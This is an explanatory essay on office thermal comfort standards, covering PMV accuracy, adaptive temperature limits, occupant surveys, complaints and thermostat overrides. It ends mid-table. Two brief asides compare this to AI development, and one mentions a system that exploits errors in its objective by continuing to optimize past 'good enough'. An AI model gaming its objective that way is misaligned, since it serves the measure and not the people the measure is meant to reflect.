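In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) used 38,851 Berkeley survey responses from 435 American office buildings to examine who was dissatisfied with office temperatures. They found that 38% of respondents were dissatisfied, and nearly two-thirds of those were women. The odds of dissatisfaction were 1.8 times as high for women as for men. Men made only 24% of the complaints about cold offices in summer. Among women, 42% said the temperature interfered with their work, while 44% of men said it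 helped them.

Most of the dissatisfied people gave the same answer for summer and winter, so many of them seem to be permanently uncomfortable. They answered from memory, though, and Parkinson and colleagues warn that the surveys, almost half of which came from California, may not represent American offices in general. They also collected 16,791 tweets about cold offices. Among the tweets whose author's gender they could infer from the username, women wrote 66%, although women made up an estimated 55% of American Twitter users. The search covered only complaints about cold, so it can't show how many people found their offices too hot.

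Raising the summer temperature to the recommended range would help many of these people and save energy. It would not remove the differences between individuals, which Gail Brager told Science News are much larger than the difference between the sexes.

### Letting people correct the shared range

Dissatisfied occupants often ask for control. In the survey by Huizenga and colleagues, their most common complaints were that their area was hotter or colder than others, that they couldn't reach the thermostat, and that other people adjusted it. Among people with their own access to a thermostat, 76% were satisfied with the temperature, compared with 56% of those without. For windows that open, the figures were 67% and 57%. Both differences remained significant after the researchers accounted for gender and type of office. Even the group with thermostats fell short of 80%.

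People with portable heaters were less satisfied than people without them (44% against 59%), and so were people with portable fans (51% against 60%). Huizenga and colleagues presume that people bring these devices to offices where the main system works badly. A survey can't separate the effect of a bad system from the benefit of the device, so measuring that benefit requires trials in which researchers supply the devices.

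Karmann and colleagues cite several field studies of heated and cooled chairs, foot warmers and desk fans. They report considerably higher satisfaction than with conventional systems, but add that few surveys cover long periods or many buildings. In Du and colleagues' aircraft experiments, a strong personal air outlet shifted the sensation vote by at least half a point.

The bell curve can be used to estimate how much a correction of that size could achieve. Suppose every occupant has a device that can shift their own vote by up to half a point in either direction, and uses it when necessary. In a room with a PMV of 0.5, the share of dissatisfied people falls from 10% to about 2.5%. At a PMV of 0.7 it falls from 15% to about 4.5%, which is lower than the 5% in a perfectly neutral room without such devices. Real devices won't work equally well for everyone, and a fan does nothing for people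 who are cold. But the calculation suggests that giving people a modest correction of their own is better than holding the shared temperature closer to neutral.

ASHRAE's 2009 revisions applied this idea to air movement. Earlier rules required that the people affected by faster air directly control it, because people's preferred air speeds differ so much. The revisions allowed moderate speeds without any control, up to about 0.3 m/s at 24 °C by ASHRAE's formula, and kept the full range of speeds for spaces where occupants could adjust the air themselves. To qualify for the full range, a building needed at least one control for every six people or every 84 square metres, so when six people share a fan, five may still have to accept a speed chosen by the sixth.

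## Setting the limits from occupants' votes and local climate

Fanger's formula predicts that fewer people will be dissatisfied the closer a room stays to a PMV of zero, which gives committees a reason to write narrow ranges. He fitted the formula to votes from people in climate chambers. Researchers have since collected enough votes in offices, classrooms and homes to check whether narrower ranges satisfy more people, and to try setting the limits directly from the votes.

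### What a narrower range achieves

Holding a building within a narrow temperature range takes more energy than letting the temperature drift, so it should benefit the occupants. Arens, Humphreys and colleagues looked for that benefit in three databases of occupant surveys in *Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?* (2010). They found no benefit for class A, the strictest of ISO's three classes, and only small differences between classes B and C.

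Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a database of 107,583 records from 28 countries. Conditions were acceptable to 77.7% of people in class A rooms, 77.3% in class B and 76.8% in class C. Questions about sensation, preference and comfort gave the same pattern. In every class, about 53% of people wanted no change in temperature. None of the differences between classes was statistically significant.

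This comparison makes the classes look more alike than they are, because every room that meets class A also meets B and C. The published counts allow a rough separation into bands that don't overlap. The last column gives Fanger's prediction, assuming that rooms are spread evenly across each band:

| Distance of PMV from zero | Votes | Acceptable | Satisfied, by Fanger's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
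| Up to 0.2 | 11,200 | 77.7% | 95% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 10,450 | 76.9% | 92% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 5,203 | 74.7% | 87% |

Acceptability falls by three percentage points towards the edge of the range, compared with the roughly seven the formula predicts. Most of the fall comes after 0.5. In an office of a hundred people, tightening control from class B to class A would satisfy less than one more person.

The bottom of the curve is also much higher than Fanger predicted. His formula gives 5% dissatisfied in a neutral room, but Li and colleagues found that dissatisfaction never fell below about 20%, whichever question they used. If the curve is nearly flat, closer temperature control won't help, so a building manager who sees one person in five complaining would do better to hand out fans.

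Keeping a building within a narrow temperature range can take a lot of energy. American commercial buildings use 44% of their energy for heating, cooling and ventilation, according to figures Li and colleagues cite. They also cite an estimate that wider temperature ranges, combined with personal control, could cut this use by 32 to 73%. That would save 14 to 32% of all the energy an average commercial building uses.

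### Why the curve is flat

People may not care much about a degree or two, in which case precise control has little value. Or they may care, but PMV may predict their comfort so poorly that rooms with different predicted votes have similar numbers of unhappy people. In that case, controlling PMV precisely is worthless, but a better measure of comfort could still justify tighter control.

Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*, found strong support for the second explanation in the same database. When they grouped people by how warm they said they felt, Fanger's curve fit well near the middle of the scale. About 5% of people who felt neutral called their conditions unacceptable, and the share rose roughly as predicted for people who felt slightly warm or slightly cool. When they grouped people by PMV instead, the pattern almost disappeared. A quarter of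 the people in rooms with a neutral PMV found the conditions unacceptable, and so did a quarter of those in rooms that should have felt "cool" or "cold".

PMV matched the actual vote only 34% of the time. About 41% of the votes were neutral, so guessing "neutral" every time would have been right more often. But this is a harsh test, because PMV predicts the average vote of a group, and people in the same room differ. Under the bell curve from the previous section, even a perfect forecast of a neutral average would match only about 48% of individual votes. PMV came close to that in the rooms it classed as neutral, matching 43% of votes.

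PMV also did poorly at predicting group averages, which is a fairer test. For each one-point rise in the predicted vote, the average actual vote rose by only 0.41. When PMV predicted "warm", people on average felt "slightly warm". Fanger and his colleague Jørn Toftum had already proposed scaling PMV down by an "expectancy factor" for buildings without air conditioning in warm climates. Cheung and colleagues point out that a similar correction would suit the whole database, although only 19% of it comes from the tropics.

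The National Academies committee on aircraft cabins took a much more favorable view in 2026, calling Fanger's model "robust and reliable" for predicting comfortable conditions in enclosed, air-conditioned spaces, provided that conditions are steady and the occupants are healthy adults. The committee relied largely on a 2008 review, which predates the big database, but field data do support the committee's conclusion. When de Dear and Brager compared whole buildings, PMV predicted the comfortable temperature in centrally air-conditioned ones very well.

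Cheung and colleagues found, however, that PMV predicted individual votes hardly more accurately in air-conditioned buildings (35%) than in naturally ventilated ones (34%). Group averages followed PMV somewhat better in air-conditioned buildings, rising by 0.53 for each predicted point, compared with 0.37 in naturally ventilated ones. Even that advantage may be partly illusory, since the thermal comfort researchers Michael Humphreys and Fergus Nicol have argued that PMV does better in air-conditioned buildings only because temperatures there vary less, which leaves fewer difficult cases to predict.

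The two assessments conflict less when PMV's uses are considered separately. A designer can use PMV to choose a sensible temperature for an air-conditioned office, but it is not accurate enough for an inspector to rank two rooms whose predicted votes differ by a few tenths. Tartarini and Schiavon (2025), in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models*, recommend using PMV only between −0.5 and +0.5, to judge whether a large group may find a room neutral. They found that outside this range it can show whether people will be on the warm or cold side of neutral, but not how far from it. The committee's description of PMV as "robust and reliable" is too strong for anything beyond these uses.

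An AI developer could face the same ambiguity. Suppose users are equally happy with an assistant whether it scores 70 or 90 on an internal quality test. The users may be easy to please, or the test may measure something they don't notice. The developer can stop optimizing the test score either way, but the assistant is good enough only if the users are easy to please.

### Taguchi's objection to flat-bottomed losses

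Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese quality engineer, objected to treating everything inside a tolerance as equally good. He argued that loss begins as soon as a product departs from its target and grows with the square of the distance, like the squared loss for a 22 °C setpoint. A room at 23.9 °C then has a loss of 3.61, and a room at 24.1 °C has a loss of 4.41. An inspector who applies limits of 20 and 24 °C passes the first and fails the second, although the first is far closer in quality to the second than to a room at 22 °C.

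Fanger's curve has almost exactly the shape of Taguchi's quadratic loss, but with a minimum of 5%. When the predicted mean vote (PMV) is close to zero, the predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD) is approximately 5 + 20.7 · PMV². A committee that sets limits at ±0.5 treats all rooms within them as equal, even though the formula predicts 5% dissatisfied at a PMV of 0 and about 10% at ±0.5.

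The survey data are only a partial answer to the objection. A yes-or-no question about acceptability can miss mild discomfort, because someone who is a little too warm may still answer yes. A question about preference should detect it sooner. Tartarini and Schiavon found that 68% of people who felt "slightly warm" wanted to be cooler, and 54% of those who felt "slightly cool" wanted to be warmer. The usual shortcut counts all of them as satisfied, so Taguchi seems right about what people feel. But the share wanting no change was also about the same in all three ISO classes, so a controller that tracked PMV more closely would barely reduce the loss.

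Work performance could matter more than comfort, because employers spend far more on salaries than on energy. *Progress in thermal comfort research over the last twenty years* (de Dear, Akimoto and colleagues, 2013) collects estimates that staff cost roughly a hundred times as much as the energy for their offices. A temperature that made people 1% more productive could pay for the whole energy bill.

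The evidence conflicts on whether performance peaks at a single temperature. Seppänen and Fisk combined data from 26 studies and found a peak at 21.6 °C. Pilcher and colleagues combined results from 22 papers and found a plateau from 21 to 27 °C. De Dear and colleagues favour the plateau and criticise Seppänen and Fisk for forcing a parabola through widely scattered points. Several of these reviewers helped develop the adaptive model, which supports wider ranges, but their criticism is fair because a parabola has only one peak and so cannot show a plateau.

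The case for a single best office temperature is therefore unproven, though even a gentle slope could be worth a lot of money. If a system might exploit errors in its objective, adding Taguchi's slope has a drawback, because it rewards the system for continuing to optimize after the result is good enough. The flat bottom was meant to remove that reward.

### One database, two ranges

A committee could derive limits directly from occupants' votes instead of testing limits that come from PMV. Li and colleagues tried two ways of doing this and got very different limits for offices.

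Votes were first sorted into one-degree bins, and only the bins in which at least 80% of people called conditions acceptable were kept. This gave ranges of 16 to 31 °C for homes and 18 to 29 °C for classrooms, but only 23 to 24 °C for offices.

Their alternative was to estimate the temperature at which each person would feel neutral, and then take the range that contains the middle 80% of those temperatures. The estimate uses the Griffiths constant, G, an assumed change in a person's vote for each degree of warming:

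neutral temperature = air temperature − vote / G

If G is 0.4, someone who votes +1 in a room at 26 °C has a neutral temperature of 26 − 2.5 = 23.5 °C. This neutral-temperature method gave ranges 7.4 to 12.2 °C wide, depending on the season and the type of building. In offices, its ranges were at least three times as wide as those from the acceptability count.

To compare the methods, Li and colleagues split the database at random into an 80% part and a 20% part, derived a range from each, and measured how far the two ranges differed. They did this 500 times. The average differences were:

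| Building type | Acceptability count | Neutral-temperature method |
|---|---|---|
| Classrooms | 5.3 °C | 0.2 °C |
| Homes | 2.6 °C | 0.2 °C |
| Offices | 0.5 °C | 0.04 °C |

They preferred the neutral-temperature method because it was more stable, could use many more votes, and gave ranges for offices similar to those from other field studies.

Stability is a weak reason to choose a method here, because it shows only that the method gives the same answer on different samples, not that people are satisfied within the range it produces. The two methods disagree most about offices, where the acceptability count was also stable to within half a degree, so random variation can't explain why the count's office range is so narrow. Agreement with other field studies is better evidence, but a committee that picks a method because it gives the expected answer can't then use that answer to confirm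 the expectation.

A deeper problem with the neutral-temperature method is that its range gets wider as people disagree more. Suppose half the people in an office feel neutral at 20 °C and the other half at 28 °C. The method gives an acceptable range of 20 to 28 °C, but at 20 °C half the office is too cold, and at 24 °C everyone is four degrees from neutral. If they all felt neutral at 24 °C, the room would be easy to run, but the method would give a range of zero width.

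The width also depends heavily on the Griffiths constant, G. In a room at 24 °C, the neutral temperatures of two people who vote −1 and +1 are 5 °C apart if G is 0.4, and 4 °C apart if it is 0.5, the value used to derive the European adaptive standard. de Dear and colleagues calculate from Fanger's model that G could be as low as 0.29, which would put the two neutral temperatures 7 °C apart, and they say that the true value "remains moot". Li and colleagues chose 0.4 over 0.5 because it brought the results closer to those of the acceptability count, which they later rejected as a method.

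The acceptability count has the opposite weakness. When a curve is nearly flat and its top is close to the pass mark, a tiny change in the pass mark moves the limits a long way. In a hypothetical office, acceptability peaks at 80.5% at 23.5 °C and falls by 0.25 × (distance from that temperature in °C)² percentage points. The acceptable range is 2.8 °C wide with a pass mark of 80% and 9.4 °C wide with a pass mark of 75%. The narrow range found for offices may therefore reflect the choice of 80% more than the temperatures at which discomfort begins.

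Neither range should go straight into a standard for offices. A better method would keep the direct question about acceptability, publish the whole curve, and show the committee what each extra point of satisfaction would require before it chooses a pass mark. It would also keep each building's data separate, which isn't possible with this database because it doesn't identify buildings. *Are we adequately accounting for human factors in analyses of thermal comfort* (2025), which uses the same database, makes a related argument for working less on "one size fits all" answers and more on how individuals differ.

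The neutral-temperature method shows how much comfortable temperatures vary around the world. Li and colleagues found a cooler range in European buildings and a warmer one in Asian buildings. The global range may be wide largely because it combines places like these, and a standard can handle such differences by letting its limits vary with local climate.

### Limits that follow the weather

De Dear and Brager (1998), in *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference*, assembled about 21,000 observations from 160 buildings to study how comfortable temperatures change with climate. They distinguished three ways people adapt: they change their clothes or open windows, their bodies acclimatize, and their expectations shift. De Dear and Brager gave little weight to acclimatization in ordinary offices. In Fanger's chamber experiments, winter swimmers, workers from a refrigerated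 storeroom and long-term residents of the tropics all preferred about the same temperature.

The next step was to estimate a comfortable indoor temperature for each building from its occupants' votes, and to plot it against the average temperature outdoors. In naturally ventilated buildings the comfortable temperature rose steeply with the outdoor temperature. In centrally air-conditioned buildings it rose much less. De Dear and Brager fitted this line to the naturally ventilated buildings:

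comfort temperature = 0.31 × mean outdoor temperature + 17.8

The outdoor figure is a monthly mean, halfway between the average daily minimum and maximum. The 80% acceptability limits are 3.5 °C above and below the comfort temperature. In a month with a mean of 25 °C, the comfort temperature is 0.31 × 25 + 17.8 = 25.55 °C, so the indoor temperature may be about 22–29 °C. By comparison, the PMV method's upper limit is about 26 °C for people in light summer clothing. If the outdoor mean falls to 15 °C, the adaptive range drops by 3.1 °C, to about 19–26 °C.

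The line comes from measurements, but the width of the band depends on Fanger's laboratory curve, in which an average vote 0.85 from neutral leaves 20% of people dissatisfied. De Dear and Brager used each building's votes to find how many degrees that represented, then averaged the results to get a band 7 °C wide for 80% acceptability. For 90% acceptability, they used an average vote of 0.5 and got 5 °C. These widths are not quite consistent. If votes change linearly with temperature, the wider band should be 0.85 / 0.5 = 1.7 times as wide as the narrower one, but it is only 1.4 times as wide.

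They also checked whether the band should be wider in some climates than in others. The rate at which votes changed with indoor temperature showed no relation to outdoor weather, so they used the same width everywhere.

ASHRAE added the method to Standard 55 in 2004 as an option with strict conditions. Occupants must control the temperature mainly by opening and closing windows within easy reach. The space can't have mechanical cooling, and any heating must be off. People must be nearly sedentary and free to change their clothes. The mean outdoor temperature must be between 10 and about 33 °C.

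The committee argued at length over these conditions. Some members wanted to include any building where people had personal control, such as offices with both windows and air conditioning. Others wanted to stay within the conditions under which researchers had collected the data, and they won. De Dear and Brager report a complaint that this was a double standard, because the committee applied the PMV method everywhere even though Fanger had not developed it from tests in any building. The complaint has some merit, but testing PMV more strictly would be a better remedy than trusting the adaptive model in untested conditions.

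The adaptive method's cut-off produces an odd result in very hot weather. At an outdoor mean of 33 °C, the method allows up to 31.5 °C indoors. Slightly above that outdoor mean, designers have to use PMV, and the indoor limit drops by more than five degrees just as the building becomes harder to cool.

Designers still apply the two methods to different kinds of space. *Indoor Thermal Environment* (2025), a set of design rules from the University of British Columbia, applies ASHRAE's adaptive method to offices with passive cooling but sets a fixed peak of 25 °C for offices with mechanical cooling. In a month with a mean outdoor temperature of 18 °C, the adaptive method's upper limit for 80% acceptability is 26.9 °C. If two neighbouring offices on the campus were both at 26 °C that month, only the one with mechanical cooling would exceed its limit.

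### Why control matters

PMV already accounts for clothing and air speed, so adjustments to these can't fully explain why it failed to predict comfort temperatures in naturally ventilated buildings. De Dear and Brager found that these adjustments explained only about half of the relationship between comfort temperature and outdoor temperature. They attributed the rest to occupants' expectations, shaped by having more control and experiencing more varied temperatures, but they inferred this from what the adjustments left unexplained. Fanger and Toftum suggested instead that people in warm climates work more slowly and produce less heat. De Dear and Brager replied that closing the gap in a typical tropical office would require heat production 20% below the estimate, which they considered unrealistic for office work.

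Later studies tested the role of control more directly. De Dear and colleagues describe a field study in a naturally ventilated office building in Berkeley, California, where people with more control over the windows voted significantly differently from those with less, even when temperature, clothing and activity were the same. In a Danish chamber experiment that de Dear and Brager cite, people strongly preferred 28 °C with an air speed they could choose to 26 °C with a fixed one. Control also had a physical effect in that experiment, because people could cool themselves with faster air.

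Boerstra, in *Personal control and thermal comfort classification*, objects that the ISO classes leave out personal control. The classes imply that tightly controlled central systems satisfy people best, whereas field studies point to personal control as a key factor. The limits of a range may therefore depend on who can change the conditions. A committee that applied the adaptive range to a building with sealed windows would be using limits that occupants had accepted in buildings where they could open the windows.

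### When the building shapes the votes

If expectations depend on experience, occupants' survey votes depend partly on the system the survey is supposed to evaluate. De Dear and Brager argue that people who spend all year in air conditioning come to expect cool, uniform temperatures and criticize small departures from them. Li and colleagues cite research by Luo and colleagues, who found that people raise their expectations quickly and rarely lower them. They suggest this could be one reason tight control fails to improve satisfaction.

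This creates a feedback loop. A standard sets a narrow range, and engineers install air conditioning to meet it. The occupants get used to the steady temperature and complain when it drifts. The next committee surveys them, finds that they tolerate little variation, and keeps the range narrow. Each step is reasonable given the evidence, but the occupants would have tolerated more variation if the first committee had chosen a wider range.

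Experience shifts the temperatures people prefer, but physiology limits how far. If people came to prefer whatever temperature they were given, every setpoint would eventually look ideal, and the field data rule this out. In places where the outdoor mean was above 23 °C, many of the naturally ventilated buildings in de Dear and Brager's database were at about 30 °C indoors. Their occupants could open windows and had plenty of experience of heat, yet their average vote was around +1 (slightly warm), and their estimated neutral temperature was only 26 to 27 °C.

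Committees can reduce the problem by comparing the same people's responses to different systems. Deuble and de Dear did this in a Sydney office building that switched between natural ventilation and air conditioning. De Dear and colleagues report that occupants accepted certain conditions when the building was naturally ventilated but rejected the same conditions when the air conditioning was running. This rules out differences between buildings or their occupants as the explanation. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of expectations, because when a building switches to air conditioning in hot weather, people have also just walked in from the heat.

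A survey confined to air-conditioned offices can't reveal any of this, however many people answer it. An AI developer would have the same problem if it set the acceptable response time for an assistant from the ratings of its current users. People used to answers in one second might reject a wait of five, while users of a slower but more careful assistant might not mind it. To find out whether five seconds is too long, the developer would have to give some users the slower version for long enough to get used to it, then compare their later ratings with their first ones.

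## What overrides and complaints show about a setpoint

Occupants also judge a temperature outside surveys, by overriding an automatic thermostat setting or complaining to the building manager. Both actions give the operator evidence from ordinary days, but that evidence is ambiguous. Someone who turns up the heating may think the setpoint is too low. The setpoint may instead be right, but faulty equipment may keep the room from reaching it. The system may have switched to a suitable night temperature before the person went to bed. Or it may be set up for a goal the person doesn't share, such as reducing demand on the electricity grid. Raising the setpoint is the right response only in the first case.

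### Requests that mostly go one way

In *Modelling and analysis of unsolicited temperature setpoint change requests in office buildings*, Gunay, Shen and colleagues (2018) studied requests from four large office buildings. In three of them, operators changed the setpoint after someone complained of heat or cold. In the fourth, occupants had their own thermostats. The default was 22 °C. According to officeinsight, most requests were to raise it in the cooling season or lower it in the heating season. The default was therefore too cool in the cooling season and too warm in the heating season, which wastes energy.

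The direction of even a few requests can show whether a setpoint is too high or too low. In the summer office from earlier sections, a setpoint of 24.5 °C leaves as many people too cold as too hot, so an operator would get similar numbers of requests for warming and cooling. At 22 °C, the average vote falls to about −0.77. By the same bell curve, about 17% of people would be too cold and only 0.2% too hot, so nearly every request would be for more warmth.

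Requests for cooler rooms in winter are more surprising, because 22 °C is the middle of the European winter range. The people who asked may have dressed more warmly than the range assumes, or sunshine and computers may have heated their rooms above the setpoint.

American offices tend to heat and cool too much because they aim for a similar temperature in every season, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study described in Buildings' trade-press article *Why Thermal Complaints Persist* (2012). Using a single setpoint for a whole building can also cause problems. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* reports that in an academic building in Ottawa, people in one zone were comfortable with slightly lower winter temperatures, which saved up to 12.7% of the energy there, while people in another zone preferred more warmth. BrainBox AI sells building controls, so it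 has an interest in this result.

Operators in the four office buildings also tended to make larger changes after a complaint than occupants made at their own thermostats. The comparison is between different buildings, but it suggests that an operator's correction is a poor measure of how much the occupant wanted the temperature to change.

### Complaints from very hot and very cold rooms

In an older and larger study, most complaints came from rooms that would have been uncomfortable for almost anyone. Federspiel (1998), in *Statistical Analysis of Unsolicited Thermal Sensation Complaints in Commercial Buildings*, analysed complaints from 690 buildings with about 23,500 occupants, who phoned problems in to a dispatcher. Only one of his two complaint logs included temperatures, and it covered 115 structures on a site near the Gulf coast of Texas where about 7,500 people worked. In the year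 from September 1995, they complained of heat 1,373 times and of cold 950 times.

Rooms averaged 26.6 °C when someone complained of heat and 18.7 °C when someone complained of cold, and the two sets of temperatures hardly overlapped. If differences in taste had caused these complaints, people would often have called the same temperature too hot and too cold. Federspiel calculated that about 96.5% of the complaints would not have occurred if every room had stayed between 70 and 75 °F (21.1 to 23.9 °C). He blamed faults and poor control rather than differences between people.

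Federspiel has strong evidence that taste was not the main cause of the complaints, but it doesn't separate broken equipment from bad settings. The log did not include each room's setpoint, so some rooms may have been exactly as cold as their settings required. In 71% of cases, technicians responded by adjusting a control setting. Federspiel, who worked for the controls manufacturer Johnson Controls, estimated that modern digital controls could have cut these complaints from 2,323 to 679 a year. He assumed that automation would have made the technicians' adjustments early enough to prevent the calls.

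The 96.5% figure is also a poor measure of mild discomfort, because few people phone about it. The Texas complaints amount to one call per person every three years, whereas more than a third of office workers in the Berkeley surveys were dissatisfied with the temperature. Even the reading on the thermometer may affect whether someone calls. Rooms at 79 °F or below accounted for 36% of the complaints about heat, and rooms at 80 °F or below accounted for 52%. Federspiel suggested that 80 °F might be a psychological trigger, though callers may have rounded their readings to it.

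Comparing the setpoint with the actual temperature can reveal a fault directly. *Genie* (2016) followed 220 people who used a software thermostat in their offices over 21 months. One of them reported that the room was at 64 °F (18 °C) although the setting was 73 °F (23 °C), the highest the system allowed. No change of setpoint could have fixed that. *Genie* reports that messages like this one helped the building manager find many unknown or unreported faults. The study also found that some thermostats changed their own settings. An analyst who counted every change as an override would have attributed these to the occupants.

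Faults can last a long time even in buildings with many sensors. *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems* (2016), based on interviews with building operators, describes software that sends an alert whenever a reading passes a fixed threshold. Faults accumulate, and operators leave some unresolved. To save money, owners also tend to install sensors only for critical faults, so a complaint may be the only sign that one office is cold.

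### Complaints from rooms that met the standard

People sometimes complain about the temperature even when it is within the limits. In *Analyzing and modeling thermal complaints in a commercial building in France*, Kocaman, Kuru and Çalış examined 53 complaints that people in a Paris building sent through an online tool between January 2017 and May 2018. All the operative temperatures they measured met the standard. They report that the PMV method predicted 4% of occupants would be dissatisfied, but 100% were.

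That contrast is misleading because the study counted only people who had complained, so the actual figure had to be 100%. The 4% can't be an ordinary PPD, since Fanger's formula never gives less than 5%. It probably means that the method classed two of the 53 cases as dissatisfied. An operator whose standard tolerates 10 or 20% dissatisfaction can expect some complaints from rooms that comply, so 53 complaints over 17 months don't show that the limits were wrong.

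Kocaman and colleagues report a more useful finding about temperature. They built a statistical model to predict complaints of "too warm" and "too cold". Operative temperature and season both had significant effects, and the model was right 90.6% of the time, although it was tested on only 53 cases. Where a room's temperature fell within the limits therefore seems to have mattered to the people who complained. The setpoint was wrong for them, but a desk fan or a foot warmer would be a better remedy than changing it for everyone.

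### Smart thermostats that saved no energy

At home, people can change the temperature in seconds without asking a manager, so they do it much more often. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for a smart thermostat. About half, chosen at random, received one free, with professional installation, while the others kept their existing thermostats. The new device let people schedule temperatures for each day, change them by phone and compare their settings with those of similar homes.

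Engineers had predicted that the device would save 1.3% of electricity and 4.0% of gas. Brandon and colleagues analyzed 18 months of meter readings, allowing for homes that never got the device installed, and estimated that it cut electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.70%. Neither effect was statistically significant. The gas estimate is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving, but the electricity estimate has a margin of error of nearly four percentage points, so it can't rule out a saving of 1.3%.

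Overrides may explain the lost gas savings, based on logs from 372 of the homes with smart thermostats. The households chose fairly efficient schedules, which averaged 78.8 °F (26 °C) for cooling and 64 °F (18 °C) for heating. But each household overrode its schedule about 1.7 times a day on average, usually to make the home cooler in summer or warmer in winter.

The households had written the schedules themselves, so nobody had imposed an energy goal on them. They seem to have wanted to save energy when they planned the week, and to have cared more about comfort once they felt cold. A few households probably had another reason for overriding their schedules. They scheduled about 55 °F (13 °C) every morning, which effectively turned the heating off, and overrode it at varying times in the afternoon or evening. This would suit people who leave at a fixed hour but don't know when they will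 be back. Their overrides were large, but were part of how they chose to run the system.

The randomization is stronger evidence for the finding on energy use than for the claim that overrides explain it. Without logs from the control homes, Brandon and colleagues couldn't tell whether people with ordinary thermostats adjusted them less. They found that households with efficient schedules used 8 to 19% less gas than the control group, but they caution against treating the difference as causal, because such households may differ in other ways.

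### When people override, and how soon

Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, studied when people manually changed the setting on about 27,000 smart thermostats. They focused on roughly 1,400 single-occupant homes, where nobody else could be adjusting the temperature. The average occupant changed the setting 0.9 times a day. Close to 60% of the changes increased energy use, but a large minority saved energy.

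The changes peaked in mid-morning on weekdays and again in the evening, around the hours when a typical schedule switches to "away" or "sleep". A person who works from home would have to override the "away" setting every weekday, even if it were ideal for an empty house. Comfy, whose app lets office workers ask for warmer or cooler air, found a similar pattern in its data from 16 buildings in 2015, with requests for warmth jumping on Monday mornings. Many operators start preparing the building about two hours before work, which may be too late after a cold weekend.

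More than half of the manual changes in Kane and Sharma's data revised a setting that the same person had made by hand, so these people were correcting themselves rather than the automatic system. Some may have treated the thermostat like a valve, turning it further to try to heat the room faster and then having to turn it back. But a higher setpoint usually makes the heating run longer rather than harder. About 20% of users made several more changes in a row after the first, which fits this mistaken belief.

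Kane and Sharma then measured how long people at home waited between one change of setting and their next correction. Half of the 2 °F (1.1 °C) corrections came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8 °F (4.4 °C) corrections came within about 15. *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications* (Sharma, 2025) repeats these medians but describes them as responses to setpoint changes of 2 and 8 °F. In the original analysis, 2 and 8 °F are the sizes of the person's own correction, which Kane and Sharma took as a measure of discomfort.

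That assumption is doubtful for people who treat the thermostat as a valve. An impatient person might act sooner and turn the dial further without being any colder than someone who waited. Almost a quarter of the changes in single-occupant homes came within ten minutes of the previous one, before most rooms would have warmed or cooled much. Kane and Sharma think the people who made these changes had noticed the earlier change or knew it was coming.

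In later work, Sharma explains the delay differently, proposing that discomfort builds up over time until the person acts. He tested this on 634 thermostats against two simpler theories: that people act when the temperature leaves a fixed comfort zone, or after a fixed delay. His theory predicted the timing of overrides better on one statistical measure and about equally well on another. If he is right, the temperature at the moment of an override isn't the edge of what the person accepts, which makes it harder to calculate limits from overrides.

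A thermostat can't record why someone adjusts it. For *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2024), Pathak, Kang and colleagues sent short phone surveys to the adults in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts, both after thermostat changes and at random times. Of 220 answers that included a reason, 118 mentioned being too hot or too cold. About 47% gave at least one other kind of reason, such as the weather outside, a daily routine or someone else in the household, but only one answer mentioned money.

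The 47% comes from surveys that asked about clothes, windows, blinds and fans as well as thermostat overrides. People who had just changed the thermostat were more likely to cite discomfort than people who got a survey at a random time. The participants were volunteers who answered mostly in mild autumn weather.

### Settings that serve the electricity grid

Many electric utilities pay households for permission to adjust their thermostats for a few hours when demand is high. During these events, the utility sets the temperature to suit the grid rather than the people in the room. In *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, Sarran, Gunay and colleagues (2021) examined 6,389 North American thermostats in summer 2019. A typical event started around 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. The override rate was 12.9%, and the utilities lost a broadly similar share of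 the expected reduction in demand.

Overrides during demand-flexibility events depended mainly on how often the household normally changed its settings, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event and the household's earlier experience of events. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022) likewise found, in about 5,000 American homes, that a history of overrides was an important predictor of new ones. Temperature and housing type also mattered. In a Massachusetts pilot that Kane and Sharma cite, up to 30% of participants overrode or opted out of an eight-hour event, compared with 10% for a three-hour event.

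These results don't prove that the households objected to the goal. A long event on a hot day also makes a home hotter, and someone who changes the thermostat every afternoon may do so out of habit during an event. A household that touches its thermostat only during events gives clearer evidence of a conflict.

The conflict may hardly matter if the temperature stays within what people accept. *The future of heat*, by the British innovation charity Nesta, reports a trial of remotely controlled heat pumps between January and April 2025. The trial moved about 30% of heating demand out of the 4 to 7 p.m. weekday peak. Manual overrides were rare, at 1 to 2%. Of the participants, 60% noticed no difference in comfort and 88% were satisfied with the indoor temperature.

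Rare overrides would be weak evidence without those survey answers, because doing nothing is easy. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared households in three programs during periods of peak demand. Homes with fully automated controls cut their consumption five times as much as homes where people had to do anything themselves. An app made no difference if people still had to act. The effort that keeps people from saving electricity by hand could also keep them from overriding an automatic setting they dislike.

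People may accept a less comfortable temperature when they know the reason for it and agree with it. On 30 January 2019, during extreme cold, a fire at a gas storage facility left Michigan short of heating fuel. That night the state sent a phone alert asking households to set their thermostats to 65 °F (18 °C) or below. Brewer and Crozier (2025), in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, compared thermostats in Michigan with those in four neighbouring states. Michigan households lowered their settings by 1.1 °F (0.6 °C) on average, and the share at or below 65 °F rose by ten percentage points.

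The gas company had already appealed to customers by email and social media, but only an extra 0.4% of households had complied before the phone alert. The alert reached far more people and carried the state's authority, so the study can't isolate the effect of a shared goal. The requested temperature also mattered. Households that normally kept their homes at 67 to 71 °F made cuts about 30% larger than those at 63 to 65 °F, many of which had already done what the alert asked. Some households seem to have treated the state's requested maximum as a target.

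### Telling the four causes apart

| What is wrong | Pattern in the data | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The number | The room reaches its setpoint, but most requests go in one direction at many times of day | The setpoint or the limits |
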